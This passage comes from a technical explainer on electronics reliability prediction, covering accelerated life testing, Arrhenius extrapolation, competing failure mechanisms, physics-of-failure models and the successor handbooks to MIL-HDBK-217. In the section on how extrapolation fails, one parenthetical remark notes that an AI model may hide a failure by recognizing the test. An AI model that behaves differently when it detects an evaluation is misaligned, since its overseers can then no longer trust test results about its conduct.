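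- **Constants for the material and construction.** Someone has to fit these to failures or to measured properties, and fit them again when the material changes.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as a failure. Libot and Milesi used a 20 percent rise in resistance for solder, twice the usual threshold for wires.

The constants in these models come from data, so the models differ from handbooks only in degree. Even the detailed simulation by Dingari and Heskett depends on a diffusion rate that an earlier researcher chose to match observed failure times. Conversely, the handbook's capacitor formula includes an Arrhenius temperature term. Applying tin-lead constants to lead-free solder is much the same mistake as applying a failure rate from 1995 to a new chip.

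The difference in degree is still considerable. Handbook factors come from field records that mix many causes of failure, whereas a laboratory can vary one stress on one kind of joint and hold everything else constant. It can also look for where a law fails, as NIST did with the 1/E model. When a material changes, a laboratory can produce new data quickly, since 1,000 one-hour cycles on a new solder take six weeks.

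## Accelerated life tests and extrapolation to normal use

Laboratories find the constants in mechanism models by making parts fail sooner than they would in use. In an *accelerated life test*, engineers raise a stress such as temperature or voltage, record when units fail, and calculate how long similar units would last under normal conditions. Testing under normal conditions often takes too long to be practical. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose schedule allows only eight months to test components that must last 10 or 15 years.

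### The steps of a test

1. The engineer chooses a stress that speeds up the failure mechanism of interest. If the product normally runs only part of the time, running it more often may be enough. In one of Escobar and Meeker's examples, a washing machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week it would last about 10 months, provided that it still survives the same number of loads.
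2. The laboratory runs groups of units at two or more levels of the stress and records when each unit fails. A unit that still works at the end counts as having lasted at least that long.
3. The engineer fits a life distribution, such as a Weibull or lognormal, to the failure times at each level.
4. The engineer fits a law that relates life to stress, such as Black's equation for electromigration.
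5. The engineer uses that law to extrapolate to the normal stress.

The first four steps deal with conditions engineers can observe in the laboratory, but the fifth depends on the same law holding at stresses where few or no units have failed.

### The Arrhenius acceleration factor

The usual law for temperature comes from the chemist Svante Arrhenius, who found it by experiment in the late 1800s. A reaction at absolute temperature $T$ has the rate

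$$r(T) = \gamma\exp\left(-\frac{E_a}{kT}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant of the material, $E_a$ the activation energy and $k$ Boltzmann's constant. Suppose that a part fails once the reaction has done a fixed amount of damage $D$. The time to failure is then $D/r(T)$, and the acceleration factor is the ratio of the times in use and in the test:

$$AF = \frac{D/r(T_{\text{use}})}{D/r(T_{\text{test}})} = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

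Both $D$ and $\gamma$ cancel out, so the engineer needs only the two temperatures and the activation energy. For a test at 125°C (398.15 kelvin), use at 46°C (319.15 kelvin) and an activation energy of 0.70 eV, with $1/k$ = 11,605 kelvin per electronvolt,

$$AF = \exp\left[0.70 \times 11{,}605 \times \left(\frac{1}{319.15} - \frac{1}{398.15}\right)\right] = e^{5.05} \approx 156$$

One hour in the oven therefore counts as 156 hours of normal use.

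If units fail at two or more temperatures, the engineer can estimate the activation energy. Suppose that half the units fail within 3,000 hours at 125°C and within 900 hours at 150°C. Then

$$E_a = \frac{k\,\ln(3{,}000/900)}{1/398.15 - 1/423.15} \approx 0.70\ \text{eV}$$

and the predicted median life at 46°C is about 53 years. But on the $1/T$ scale, 46°C is more than four times as far from 125°C as 150°C is, so the extrapolation magnifies errors. If the median life at 150°C had been 1,080 hours instead of 900, the activation energy would be 0.59 eV and the predicted life only 25 years. A result 20 percent better in the hottest oven would cut the prediction by half.

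Whether the Arrhenius law applies depends on the failure mechanism. Escobar and Meeker note that damage often involves several reactions, each with its own activation energy. The law still works if one slow step controls the whole process, but they call this a strong assumption that engineers can rarely verify completely. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reports in *Electronic Materials Aging* (2020) that the rates of most physical processes in electronic materials depend on temperature in a more complicated way than the Arrhenius law describes, so tests based on the law may give wrong lifetimes.

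The Arrhenius law has a better record in some applications. Escobar and Meeker quote the statistician Wayne Nelson, who wrote that if motor insulation data do not fit the law, the data are suspect rather than the law. Henry Eyring's more theoretical version adds another temperature term, which usually makes little difference. In one of Escobar and Meeker's examples, it raises the acceleration factor from 491 to 586, about as much as changing the activation energy by 0.03 eV would.

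### A memory-chip test without failures

The satellite circuit card that The Aerospace Corporation invented for its guidelines includes a memory chip of 4 billion bits. The vendor gave a failure rate of 27 FIT at 46°C, based on accelerated tests. The analysts worried that this rate might be too low, so they had 150 of the chips tested for 720 hours, in groups of 50 at 125, 135 and 150°C.

No chip failed, so the analysts had no failure times for fitting a life distribution and could not estimate the activation energy. The Aerospace Corporation assumed 0.70 eV, as the vendor had. Each group ran for 36,000 device-hours, and the acceleration factors were 156, 257 and 521, so the test was equivalent to about 33.6 million device-hours at 46°C.

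A test without failures can give only an upper limit on the failure rate. The calculation is the same as for demonstrating 10 FIT, but at 60 percent confidence instead of 90, which is also the level behind the other vendor figures on the card. With $T$ as the equivalent device-hours,

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.4}{T} = \frac{0.916}{33.6 \times 10^{6}} \approx 27\ \text{FIT}$$

The Aerospace Corporation considered this close enough to the vendor's figure to confirm the vendor's analysis. But the result depends heavily on the assumed activation energy:

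| Assumed activation energy | Factor at 125°C | Factor at 135°C | Factor at 150°C | Equivalent device-hours at 46°C | Upper limit at 60 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 37 | 53 | 87 | 6.4 million | 144 FIT |
| 0.7 eV | 156 | 257 | 521 | 33.6 million | 27 FIT |
| 0.9 eV | 661 | 1,257 | 3,113 | 181 million | 5 FIT |

The highest limit is 28 times the lowest, and the test provides no reason to prefer one row to another.

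#### Why the agreement confirms little

The 27 FIT figure depends only on the number of chips, the test hours, the temperatures and the assumed activation energy. A chip a hundred times as reliable would have produced the same figure. If the laboratory had tested 75 chips instead of 150 and none had failed, the figure would have been 54 FIT, and the vendor's claim would have looked optimistic by a factor of two.

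If the true activation energy is below 0.70 eV, both figures are too low, and comparing them cannot reveal the error.

The test does provide some evidence against a very high failure rate. If the activation energy is 0.70 eV, the test would have had a 5 percent chance of producing no failures at a true rate of 89 FIT. That chance would have been 40 percent at 27 FIT, 71 percent at 10 FIT and 97 percent at 1 FIT, so the test can hardly distinguish between these three rates. If the activation energy is 0.5 eV, the rate that gives a 5 percent chance rises to about 470 FIT.

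Six units of another memory chip on the card, a small erasable one, failed in the vendor's tests at 150°C. Its estimated rate is still only 0.475 FIT, 57 times lower than the limit for the chip that never failed, because its vendor had accumulated the equivalent of 15.4 billion device-hours. A large programmable chip and a timer chip both had no failures, but the vendor figures are 11 FIT at 55°C for the programmable chip and 0.145 FIT for the timer, because the programmable chip had far fewer equivalent device-hours. A designer who ranks parts by such figures may therefore be ranking them partly by how much testing each vendor did.

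The test is more informative about wear-out caused by heat. Assuming an activation energy of 0.70 eV, every chip survived the equivalent of 13 to 43 years at 46°C, depending on its group. With 0.5 eV, the range is only 3 to 7 years, which might not cover a five-year mission.

### How extrapolation fails

According to Quanterion's *Using Accelerated Life Testing to Assess Warranty Risk*, the most significant potential problem with accelerated tests is that they can produce failure modes that do not represent normal use. For example, a high stress can start a mechanism that would never occur in service. Escobar and Meeker report a test of light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two currents. A diode counted as failed when its light output fell to 60 percent of the original. No diode had dimmed that far by the end, so the analysts extrapolated each one's decline. At the highest stress,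 130°C and 40 milliamps, a new failure mode had appeared. When engineers included those data, they got physically impossible estimates of life at 20°C and 20 milliamps.

In a related analysis, a model that included an interaction between temperature and current fitted the high-stress data better, but it predicted a shorter life in normal use than in the test. Both errors were easy to notice because the results were absurd, but a new mechanism that made the predicted life wrong by a factor of five could easily have gone unnoticed.

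The test conditions can also hide a mechanism that matters in use. Porter, in *Wrong Method*, describes valves that failed only within a certain temperature range and performed well above and below it. A test at one or two fixed temperatures would have missed the fault. JASON, which was studying electronics that spend decades unpowered in stored nuclear weapons, warned that tests at excessive voltage may provide little useful information about how such parts age. (An AI model may hide a failure in another way, by recognizing the test.)

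#### Two mechanisms in one test

If several mechanisms operate in the test, extrapolating with a single activation energy can give a badly wrong prediction. Suppose a chip has one mechanism with an activation energy of 1.0 eV and another with 0.3 eV. At 125°C, the first produces 9,000 FIT and the second 1,000 FIT. At a use temperature of 46°C, the first rate is divided by 1,360 but the second by only 8.7, which leaves 6.6 FIT from the first mechanism and 115 FIT from the second. The second mechanism, which causes a tenth of the failures in the test, therefore causes 95 percent of those in use.

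An analyst who tested this chip at 125 and 150°C without separating the mechanisms would find an activation energy of 0.96 eV and predict a failure rate of 10 FIT, when the true rate is 121 FIT. Testing a third group at 135°C would not reveal the mistake, because its failure rate would differ from the fitted line by only 1 percent.

Independent mechanisms always make this kind of extrapolation too optimistic, because those with low activation energies become relatively more important as the temperature falls. If the two reactions are instead successive steps in one process, the part lasts longer than predicted, because the step with the higher activation energy takes up more of the total time at low temperatures.

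#### A compressor and a battery

*Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) describes how General Electric designed, tested and began to produce a cheaper refrigerator compressor between 1983 and 1986. The company stopped the accelerated tests after a year without failures, and by 1987 more than a million compressors were in service. The first one failed after a year and a half. Nearly all of them would have failed early, and General Electric spent more than $450 million replacing the ones it could find.

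The other case is a lead-acid battery that AT&T designed in 1972. An accelerated test predicted a life of 70 years, and the company installed hundreds of thousands of the batteries during the 1970s. Problems began in 1978, and AT&T had to replace a large proportion of the batteries. The predicted life was too long for many units, probably by a factor of about ten. The compressor test had produced no failures from which to predict a life.

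Such cases support a strict limit on extrapolation. Escobar and Meeker quote R. A. Evans, who wrote in 1991 that acceleration factors of 10 were not unreasonable but that much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination". The factors of 156 to 521 in the memory-chip test are far above this limit. But with a factor of 10, the same 150 chips would have to run for 2.6 years without a failure to reach the 27 FIT figure. Evans argued that only a physical model or experimental evidence can justify trusting an accelerated test, and that the lack of a faster method does not.

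### Checks on the extrapolation

The most direct check on an accelerated test is to open the failed units and find out what broke. If the same mechanism also occurs in returned products, the test is at least relevant. If there are several mechanisms, the analyst can fit each one separately, counting a unit that failed from another cause as having survived the mechanism being fitted up to the time it failed.

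A second check uses the shape of the life distribution. If the stress only speeds up time by a factor $AF$, a part with a Weibull life in normal use has the following reliability in the test:

$$R_{\text{test}}(t) = R_{\text{use}}(AF \cdot t) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{t}{\eta/AF}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

The characteristic life falls from $\eta$ to $\eta/AF$, but the shape parameter $\beta$ stays the same. A different $\beta$ at the highest stress therefore suggests a new mechanism. Meeker adds that a change of slope in a Weibull plot of one set of failure times often indicates a different failure mode.

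This check is useful but not conclusive. With ten failures at each of two stress levels, the estimated shapes must differ by about a factor of two before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Two mechanisms can also have the same shape. Escobar and Meeker point out that in metal fatigue, lives typically vary less at higher stress, so a changing shape does not always mean a new mechanism.

Engineers can also shorten the extrapolation by testing some units close to normal conditions. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of an electronic device that had to work at 10°C. None of the 30 units tested at 10°C failed, while 10 of 100 failed at 40°C, 9 of 20 at 60°C and 14 of 15 at 80°C. The large group at 40°C produced enough failures to be useful at a fairly low stress. Early failures at 10°C would have contradicted the extrapolation, but 30 survivors do not confirm it very strongly.

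Finally, the analyst can change the assumptions and see how much the estimate changes. Escobar and Meeker describe springs tested under different amounts of compression. Under one form of the stress law, 10 percent of springs would fail within 900 million cycles in use. Under another, 10 percent would fail within 84 million. The data favored the first form but could not rule out the second, so a cautious designer would use the lower figure.

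The memory-chip test allowed only the last of these checks, because there were no failed chips to examine and no shapes to compare. Its lowest temperature was 79 degrees above the temperature in normal use.

### Tests made to find weaknesses

Engineers use a *highly accelerated life test* (HALT) during design to find a product's weak points. Despite its name, the test does not measure life. According to Electronic Design's *MIL-HDBK-217 vs. HALT/HASS*, engineers raise the stress in steps, well beyond what the product will meet in use, until the product fails. They then make a temporary repair, raise the stress further and repeat until they know the levels at which the product stops working and at which it suffers permanent damage.

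Engineers have to decide whether each failure could also happen in normal use, because fixing one that couldn't wastes money. Escobar and Meeker cite a case from Nelson in which engineers made a costly effort to remove a failure mode that only the high stress could cause.

HALT mainly yields a list of weaknesses and stress limits rather than lifetimes, so it cannot provide a failure rate. No acceleration factor converts a limit of 140°C, for example, into years of life at 40°C. Engineers also change the product after each failure, so the units that failed differ from the ones customers will buy. Meeker's *More Pitfalls of Accelerated Tests* (2013) lists predicting life from a HALT as a mistake.

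Manufacturers often follow HALT with *highly accelerated stress screening* (HASS) in production, using the limits from HALT to choose stresses that expose defective units. Electronic Design reports that the two methods find hidden defects that would very likely cause failures in the field, but it gives no test results to support this. JASON warns that a screen harsh enough to find defects may also damage units that pass it, and the manufacturer then ships these "walking wounded" to customers.

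## From single mechanisms to a prediction for a whole product

An accelerated test shows how quickly one mechanism damages one kind of part. A whole product can fail in many places, and through several mechanisms at each, so an analyst has to decide which mechanisms to model and how to combine the results.

### The procedure

Peter and colleagues describe a sequence that ends with accepting or rejecting a design, and Lindsey gives a similar method in her guide for NASA. The main steps are:

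1. The analyst describes the loads that the product will meet in storage, transport and use.
2. For each place where the product could fail, the analyst lists the mechanisms that could cause damage there and the failure modes they would produce.
3. The analyst chooses a model for each mechanism, such as the Norris-Landzberg equation for solder, and collects the dimensions, material constants and stresses it needs.
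4. The analyst estimates how much these inputs vary between units and users, which turns each predicted life into a distribution.
5. The analyst combines the distributions into a reliability function for the product. The design is acceptable if this function stays above the required value for the required time.

Lindsey defines physics of failure broadly. Her definition includes Weibull fits to test and field data, and she uses theoretical models where such data don't exist.

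The variation in step 4 can change the answer a great deal. With the lead-free solder constants, equipment that warms and cools by 48 degrees a day lasts 38 percent fewer cycles than equipment that changes by 40 degrees, even if the highest temperature is the same. Lindsey's treatment of radiation damage in spacecraft accounts for variation in both the load and the part:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int g(D)\,F(D)\,dD$$

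Here $g(D)$ is the probability density of the radiation dose $D$ over the mission, and $F(D)$ is the fraction of parts that a dose of $D$ destroys. Suppose a mission has a 90 percent chance of a low dose, which destroys 1 part in 1,000, and a 10 percent chance of a solar storm, which destroys 1 in 5. The probability that a part fails is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1 percent. An analyst who used only the most likely dose would predict 0.1 percent.

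The constants are uncertain too. Pandian and colleagues list published activation energies for oxide breakdown that range from 0.3 to 2 eV, and they criticize handbooks for temperature factors that depend on this value. Physics-of-failure models need the same constants, so they are just as sensitive to which value is chosen.

### Combining competing mechanisms

Lindsey gives the example of a component that has a good record on the ground and is proposed for a space mission. It has a 20 percent chance of failing from ordinary causes during the mission and a 70 percent chance of failing from radiation. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the component survives with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so it has a 76 percent chance of failing.

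The same multiplication works at every age. If the mechanisms are independent and the product fails as soon as one of them causes a failure, then

$$R(t) = \prod_j R_j(t), \qquad h(t) = \sum_j h_j(t)$$

The failure rates add up, as they do in a handbook, but here they can change with age.

For example, a product might have two failure mechanisms, solder fatigue and oxide breakdown. Time to failure from solder fatigue follows a Weibull distribution with shape 4 and a characteristic life of 20 years. Time to failure from oxide breakdown follows one with shape 1.5 and a characteristic life of 60 years.

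| Age (years) | Survive solder fatigue | Survive oxide breakdown | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 93.4% | 87.8% |
| 15 | 72.9% | 88.2% | 64.3% |
| 20 | 36.8% | 82.5% | 30.3% |

Oxide breakdown causes about 86 percent of the failures in the first five years, even though adding it to solder fatigue lowers the median life only from 18.2 to 17.1 years. Analysts often rank mechanisms by predicted time to failure and concentrate on the shortest. Here, considering only solder fatigue would give a five-year failure probability of 0.4 percent instead of 2.8 percent, a serious error for anyone setting a warranty.

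#### Where independence fails

Mechanisms and parts are not independent if they share a load that varies. Lindsey warns that a spare unit gives little protection against accumulated radiation damage, even if it stays switched off, because radiation damages the spare too. In the solar storm example, multiplying 2.1 percent by itself gives a 0.04 percent chance of losing both the main part and an identical spare. The true figure is about 0.4 percent, because nearly all double failures happen in a storm. The analyst can avoid this error by multiplying the probabilities at each dose before averaging over the doses.

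Multiplying survival probabilities is also wrong when two loads damage the same spot. Suppose that a solder joint would last 100 days with vibration alone and 100 days with temperature cycles alone. Treating these as competing mechanisms gives a life of 100 days, but each load uses up 1 percent of the joint's life per day, so it should fail after about 50. Engineers usually handle this with Miner's rule, which adds up the fractions of life used and predicts failure when the sum reaches one:

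$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i} = 1$$

where $n_i$ is the number of cycles at load $i$ and $N_i$ is the number that would break the joint at that load alone.

Lindsey recognizes that most findings overlap or depend on each other, but her worked example treats two causes of failure as independent. It combines a 20 percent chance of ordinary failure with a 12 percent chance of failure from a manufacturing fault. To avoid double counting, she subtracts 0.2 × 0.12 from the sum and gets 29.6 percent. That product equals the overlap only if the causes are independent. If they aren't, the combined chance of failure could be anywhere from 20 to 32 percent, depending on the true overlap.

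### Checks against real lifetimes

The best-documented test of a physics-of-failure prediction used circuit boards under the hood of a Toyota 4Runner. Mishra (2003), in *Life Consumption Monitoring for Electronics*, describes two such experiments, done at the University of Maryland under Michael Pecht. Electronics Cooling also credits Ramakrishnan and colleagues with work on the experiments. Each board had large components soldered directly to its surface, without flexible leads. Sensors recorded vibration, and temperature every minute, as the car drove around the Washington area. A board counted as failed after 15 brief jumps in electrical resistance.

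| | First board (days) | Second board (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual life | 39 | 66 |
| Prediction from measured loads | 40 | 61 |
| Prediction from loads in an earlier, similar test | 25 | 46 |
| Prediction from loads in an SAE handbook | 34 | 33 |

The predictions from measured loads were within 8 percent of the actual lives. The first prediction accounts for a collision in which another car hit the test car. The board's acceleration reached 45 g peak to peak, compared with about 2 g in normal driving. Mishra calculated that the collision used up 15 percent of the solder's life and shortened the prediction from 46 days to 40.

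These experiments compared sources of load data. Mishra used all three sets of loads in physics-based damage models, and the SAE handbook provided temperatures and vibration levels, not failure rates. The results therefore do not show that physics of failure is more accurate than MIL-HDBK-217.

The accurate predictions also came too late for a designer to use, since they relied on loads recorded while the boards were wearing out. The predictions available before the tests used borrowed loads and gave lives 13 to 50 percent too short. That is still good by the standards of the handbook comparisons, and underestimating life is safer than overestimating it.

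But the conditions were favorable. Mishra acknowledges that the boards were designed to fail at the solder joints and that the software was well calibrated for this type of component. He expects that more complex boards could produce larger errors. Chance probably helped too. If solder life has a Weibull shape of 4, the standard deviation among identical boards is about 28 percent of the mean, so even a perfect model would often miss the life of a single board by more than 8 percent.

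#### Other evidence

Systematic comparisons with field lifetimes are few, and there seems to be nothing for physics of failure on the scale of the Army's survey of handbook predictions. The other published cases mostly test something narrower:

- CALCE (2024), the University of Maryland's Center for Advanced Life Cycle Engineering, describes a military control module with 5,000 units in the field and a required life of 20 years. Its analysis identified one chip package as weak, with an expected life of 6.5 years. Tests then produced the predicted failures, and CALCE estimates that a redesign avoided $27 million in costs. This supports the prediction of where the module would fail, but it isn't a measurement of life in service.
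- Pandian and colleagues report a project on a helicopter gear in which engineers had deliberately started a crack. Combining sensor data with physics models improved predictions of the gear's condition. The engineers already knew which fault to look for, and the gear was not electronic.
- Ganesan (2004), in *System Level Approach for Life Consumption Monitoring of Electronics*, presents a new method for predicting remaining life but validates it on an earlier monitoring case study, which adds little independent evidence.
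- Electronics Cooling mentions an assessment that expected no electrical failure for another forty missions. That is a forecast, and it would take many missions to check.

#### The role of CALCE

Much of the case against handbooks comes from CALCE, which also develops the physics-of-failure alternative. CALCE researchers wrote the critique by Peter and colleagues, and the paper by Pandian and colleagues has five authors, three of them from CALCE. Pecht, who belongs to the center, supervised Mishra and Ganesan. CALCE also developed calcePWA, the software used for the under-hood predictions and the control module analysis.

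The criticism may still be right, but the same group has decided how the two methods are compared, and it has published far more tests of handbook predictions than of its own.

The handbook side has similar interests. In *An objective look at predictions*, Nicholls (2012) describes more than 25 years of passionate debate and aims to show when empirical and physics-based models are each appropriate. He wrote it at the Reliability Information Analysis Center, which developed the handbook successors PRISM and 217Plus.

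### Objections to physics of failure

Defenders of empirical models argue that the data needed for physics-of-failure models are often proprietary. Peter and colleagues reprint a 1993 reply that this information is accessible from the design and manufacturing processes of leading electronics companies. That helps a chip maker analyzing its own chip, but not a radar builder that buys chips from 50 suppliers. Access can be difficult even within one organization. Lindsey reports that restrictions and separate data stores have held back this kind of analysis at NASA.

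A more fundamental objection is that the predicted failure rate leaves out any mechanism that nobody models. Users of commercial tools can easily overlook this. *Using physics of failure to predict system level reliability for avionic electronics* describes software that predicts a product's life from its design files, but the failure rate it calculates covers only fatigue of solder joints and plated holes and one kind of short circuit inside the board. Lindsey warns users to find out which mechanisms their tool includes.

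Her remedy is to bring in failure rates from records, which can include failures that nobody has explained. The analyst then has to avoid counting any failures twice. In her example, a handbook gives a rate of 1.33 failures per million hours that already includes the effects of heat, so the analyst shouldn't add a separate result for heat. The analyst can also update a handbook rate $\lambda_0$ with experience:

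$$\lambda = \frac{\delta + r}{\delta/\lambda_0 + T}$$

where $r$ is the number of failures in $T$ hours and $\delta$ sets how much weight the handbook gets. If the standard deviation of the handbook rate is half its value, as Lindsey suggests, $\delta$ is 4, and the handbook counts for as much as four observed failures. About 7.1 million hours without a failure would then lower the rate from 1.33 to about 0.4 per million hours. This makes the prediction more complete, but it also brings back the dependence on old records that physics of failure was meant to end.

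Effort is another obstacle, because a physics-based prediction for the 100-part satellite card would need detailed inputs for every part that matters. The 1993 reply points to automated tools and argues that the analysis pays for itself through fewer failed tests and lower support costs. This is plausible when a company will build thousands of a module, but less so when it is preparing a bid that it may lose.

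Critics also argue that the models describe sound parts and miss random manufacturing defects. A model can calculate how much sooner a solder joint with a large void will crack, which helps decide which defects to reject, but it cannot calculate how many joints have such voids. If 1 joint in 10,000 is defective and a board has 1,000 joints, about 10 percent of boards contain at least one bad joint. Early failures may then depend more on the fraction of defective joints, which has to be measured by inspection or testing, than on the fatigue life of a good joint.

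### Monitoring products in service

Peter and colleagues attribute most of the weaknesses of physics of failure to not knowing the exact conditions of use and to the randomness of degradation. Their main solution is to put sensors in the product. Mathew, Rodgers and colleagues divide such monitoring into three kinds. *Diagnostics* identifies a product's present condition and the likely causes of a fault. *Prognostics* predicts the time to failure from early signs of a fault. *Life consumption monitoring* calculates the damage from the loads the product has undergone.

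Mishra's boards show how life consumption monitoring works. Mishra reduced the temperature record to peaks and valleys and paired them into complete cycles, 275 for the first board and 423 for the second. He then used damage models to calculate the fraction of the solder's life that these cycles and the vibration had used up, and subtracted each day's share from the remaining life. The method doesn't need every reading, since discarding 96 percent of the second board's temperature data changed the calculated thermal damage by less than 5 percent.

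Vibration caused 95 percent of the calculated damage to the first board and 87 percent to the second. Testing the boards only with temperature cycles would therefore have left out the larger cause of damage.

The forecasts varied more during use than the final figures suggest. On day 24 of the first test, soon after the collision, a trend line through all the data predicted a total life of 40 days, while a line through the last three points predicted 26. An owner who relied on the recent trend would have replaced the board about two weeks early.

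Monitoring can also catch some failures that nobody modeled. Pandian and colleagues describe systems that detect changes in a measurable quantity such as resistance, and small devices called "canaries" that reveal damage before the main product fails. These methods work only if the damage produces a warning sign early enough for someone to act.

Even perfect monitoring would not replace a prediction made during design. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that the process "does not predict reliability" but assesses it from measurements in use. An airline can use it to decide when to replace a circuit board, but the designer has to choose the solder, and the buyer a supplier, before there is anything to measure.

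## Later standards: Telcordia SR-332, 217Plus, FIDES and IEEE 1413

A designer who has nothing to measure yet and no time to model every failure mechanism can use a newer handbook. Telcordia SR-332, 217Plus and FIDES are all meant to correct faults in MIL-HDBK-217, and some include ideas from physics of failure. With all three, the designer still assigns each part a constant failure rate during its useful life and adds up the rates. IEEE 1413 instead lists what a prediction of any kind must disclose, and it has no formula.

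### Telcordia SR-332

SR-332 began as Bellcore's handbook for telephone equipment, and its part formula is a shorter version of the military one:

$$\lambda = \lambda_G\,\pi_Q\,\pi_S\,\pi_T$$

Here $\lambda_G$ is a generic failure rate, and the factors stand for quality, electrical stress and temperature. The user applies an environment factor later, to a whole unit such as a circuit board. For the small switching transistor on its imaginary satellite card, The Aerospace Corporation calculated 3.44 × 1 × 0.549 × 1, or 1.89 FIT. MIL-HDBK-217 gives about 64 FIT for the same transistor, or 0.80 FIT with the VITA corrections. (The 0.80 includes a factor of 0.5 for space flight that the 1.89 lacks, so these two figures are closer than they look.)

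SR-332 also makes a limited allowance for early failures through a "first-year multiplier", the ratio of a part's failures in its first year in the field to its failures in a later year. The multiplier depends on how long the manufacturer ran the part before delivery.

#### Updating a handbook rate with data

The larger change is that users can combine the handbook rate with their own burn-in, laboratory and field results. The method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a prior estimate and adjusts it as evidence arrives. The simplest version is the formula that Lindsey uses for NASA, which adds the $r$ failures seen in $T$ device-hours to an imaginary record of $\delta$ failures in $\delta/\lambda_0$ device-hours. The result is a weighted average of the handbook rate $\lambda_0$ and the observed rate:

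$$\lambda = w\,\lambda_0 + (1-w)\,\frac{r}{T}, \qquad w = \frac{\delta/\lambda_0}{\delta/\lambda_0 + T}$$

If the handbook's rate of 1.89 FIT for the transistor counts as two failures, a number chosen for illustration, the prior is equivalent to 2/(1.89 × 10⁻⁹), or about 1.06 billion device-hours. If 500,000 of these transistors then run for a year and two fail, they add 4.38 billion device-hours. The observed rate is 0.46 FIT, the handbook's weight is 19 percent, and the updated rate is 4/(5.44 × 10⁹), or 0.74 FIT. SR-332 also reports an upper 90 percent confidence level, so the analyst can add that the rate is probably below 1.23 FIT.

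With that much data, the choice of handbook hardly matters. With little data, it determines the answer:

| Field data | Updated rate, starting from 1.89 FIT | Updated rate, starting from 64 FIT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.89 | 64 |
| 10 million device-hours, no failures | 1.87 | 48 |
| 1 billion device-hours, no failures | 0.97 | 1.9 |
| 4.38 billion device-hours, two failures | 0.74 | 0.91 |

A handbook rate that is too low is much harder to correct. If the starting rate were 0.05 FIT, two failures would correspond to 40 billion device-hours. Even 44 failures in 4.38 billion device-hours, an observed rate of 10 FIT, would raise the estimate only to about 1 FIT. An analyst with an optimistic prior should therefore give it less weight than two failures. The update still assumes a constant rate, so it cannot show when parts will wear out.

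The Aerospace Corporation praised SR-332 for being kept up to date, but the edition it listed in October 2024 was Issue 4, from 2016.

### 217Plus

In 2006 the Reliability Information Analysis Center published the equations behind the PRISM program as the *Handbook of 217Plus Reliability Prediction Models*. Quanterion, which now maintains the handbook, said it was meant to fill the gap left when the Defense Department stopped updating MIL-HDBK-217. The latest edition that The Aerospace Corporation lists is from 2015.

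#### Adding instead of multiplying

The case for the new formula comes from Nicholls (2007), in *New Reliability Prediction Methodology Incorporates Field and Test Experience*, who worked at the center that published it. Each part has a separate failure rate for each class of cause:

$$\lambda_p = \lambda_o\pi_o + \lambda_e\pi_e + \lambda_c\pi_c + \lambda_i + \lambda_{sj}\pi_{sj}$$

The terms cover operation, the environment while the part is dormant, power and temperature cycling, induced failures such as electrical overstress, and solder joints. Each pi factor multiplies only its own term.

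Nicholls objects to the old multiplicative form mainly because it gives unrealistic rates when all the factors are at their highest or lowest. Suppose a part has a rate of 10 FIT in ordinary conditions, with 4 from operation, 2 from dormancy, 2 from cycling, 1 from solder joints and 1 from overstress. If harsh conditions make each of the first three causes five times as frequent, the sum rises to 42 FIT, while a handbook that multiplied the whole rate by three factors of 5 would give 1,250 FIT. In mild conditions, with three factors of 0.2, the sum falls to 3.6 FIT and the product to 0.08 FIT. The highest additive prediction is therefore about 12 times the lowest, compared with more than 15,000 times for the multiplicative one.

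Adding terms suits causes that act separately, while multiplying suits stresses that drive the same mechanism, as current and heat do in electromigration. 217Plus still multiplies within each term. Causes can be hard to separate, however. Peter and colleagues point out that PRISM's terms for temperature cycling and solder joints overlap, because temperature cycling cracks solder joints. PRISM also gave solder joints a constant failure rate, although they fail by wear-out. It ignored the solder and board materials, so switching from tin-lead to lead-free solder would not have changed the prediction.

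The separate dormancy term replaces the old practice of multiplying an operating rate by 0.03 or 0.1. It also changes the unit of time to calendar hours. For a card powered 80 percent of the time, the user has to divide the result by 0.8 before comparing it with a rate per operating hour.

#### Process grades

In 217Plus, the analyst adds up the part failure rates and multiplies the total by the sum of seven *process grades*, which cover design, manufacturing, parts quality, system management, induced failures, wear-out and faults that nobody can reproduce. The grades come from answers to questions about how the company works. They add up to 1 for typical commercial practice, and better practices lower the sum. 217Plus has no quality factor for individual parts.

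Nicholls gives predictions for one card, a digital multiplexer at 70°C in a sheltered ground location. With typical grades, the rate is 4.89 failures per million operating hours, compared with 26.76 under the last edition of MIL-HDBK-217. The best commercial grades lower it to 0.30 and the worst raise it to 19.65, so the grades alone can change the prediction by a factor of 65. So large an effect is a concern because the grades come from a questionnaire, especially if the company answering it wants a good figure. Another drawback, noted by The Aerospace Corporation, is that the grades apply at the system level, so the analyst cannot mark down one doubtful part.

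(The same comparison suggests caution about new editions in general. Bellcore's handbook gave this card 35 failures per million hours in Issue 4 and 138 in Issue 5.)

#### The field evidence for PRISM

Nicholls cites three companies that compared PRISM with field results:

- TRW Automotive found a very strong correlation with six months of warranty data, but only after it had fed the warranty data into the prediction.
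- Northrop Grumman found that PRISM predicted longer lives than three airborne circuit cards achieved. The predictions improved when engineers replaced the default stresses with more realistic ones.
- Raytheon compared predictions for three military aircraft units. Two were within 3 percent of the observed failure rate and the third within 18 percent, all with default grades.

The first result is circular, and in the second the engineers knew the answer before they changed the inputs. Raytheon's result is by far the best evidence, and it is better than almost any published result for MIL-HDBK-217. But some of the agreement must be luck unless Raytheon recorded about 1,100 failures for each unit. The relative random error in an observed failure rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so measuring a rate to within 3 percent takes about that many. Three units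 are also too few to show how large the prediction error usually is.

### FIDES

A group of French and other European aerospace and defense companies, including Airbus, Thales and MBDA, developed FIDES under the supervision of the French Ministry of Defense and issued it in 2004. Its general formula has three factors:

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{Physical}}\;\Pi_{PM}\;\Pi_{\text{Process}}$$

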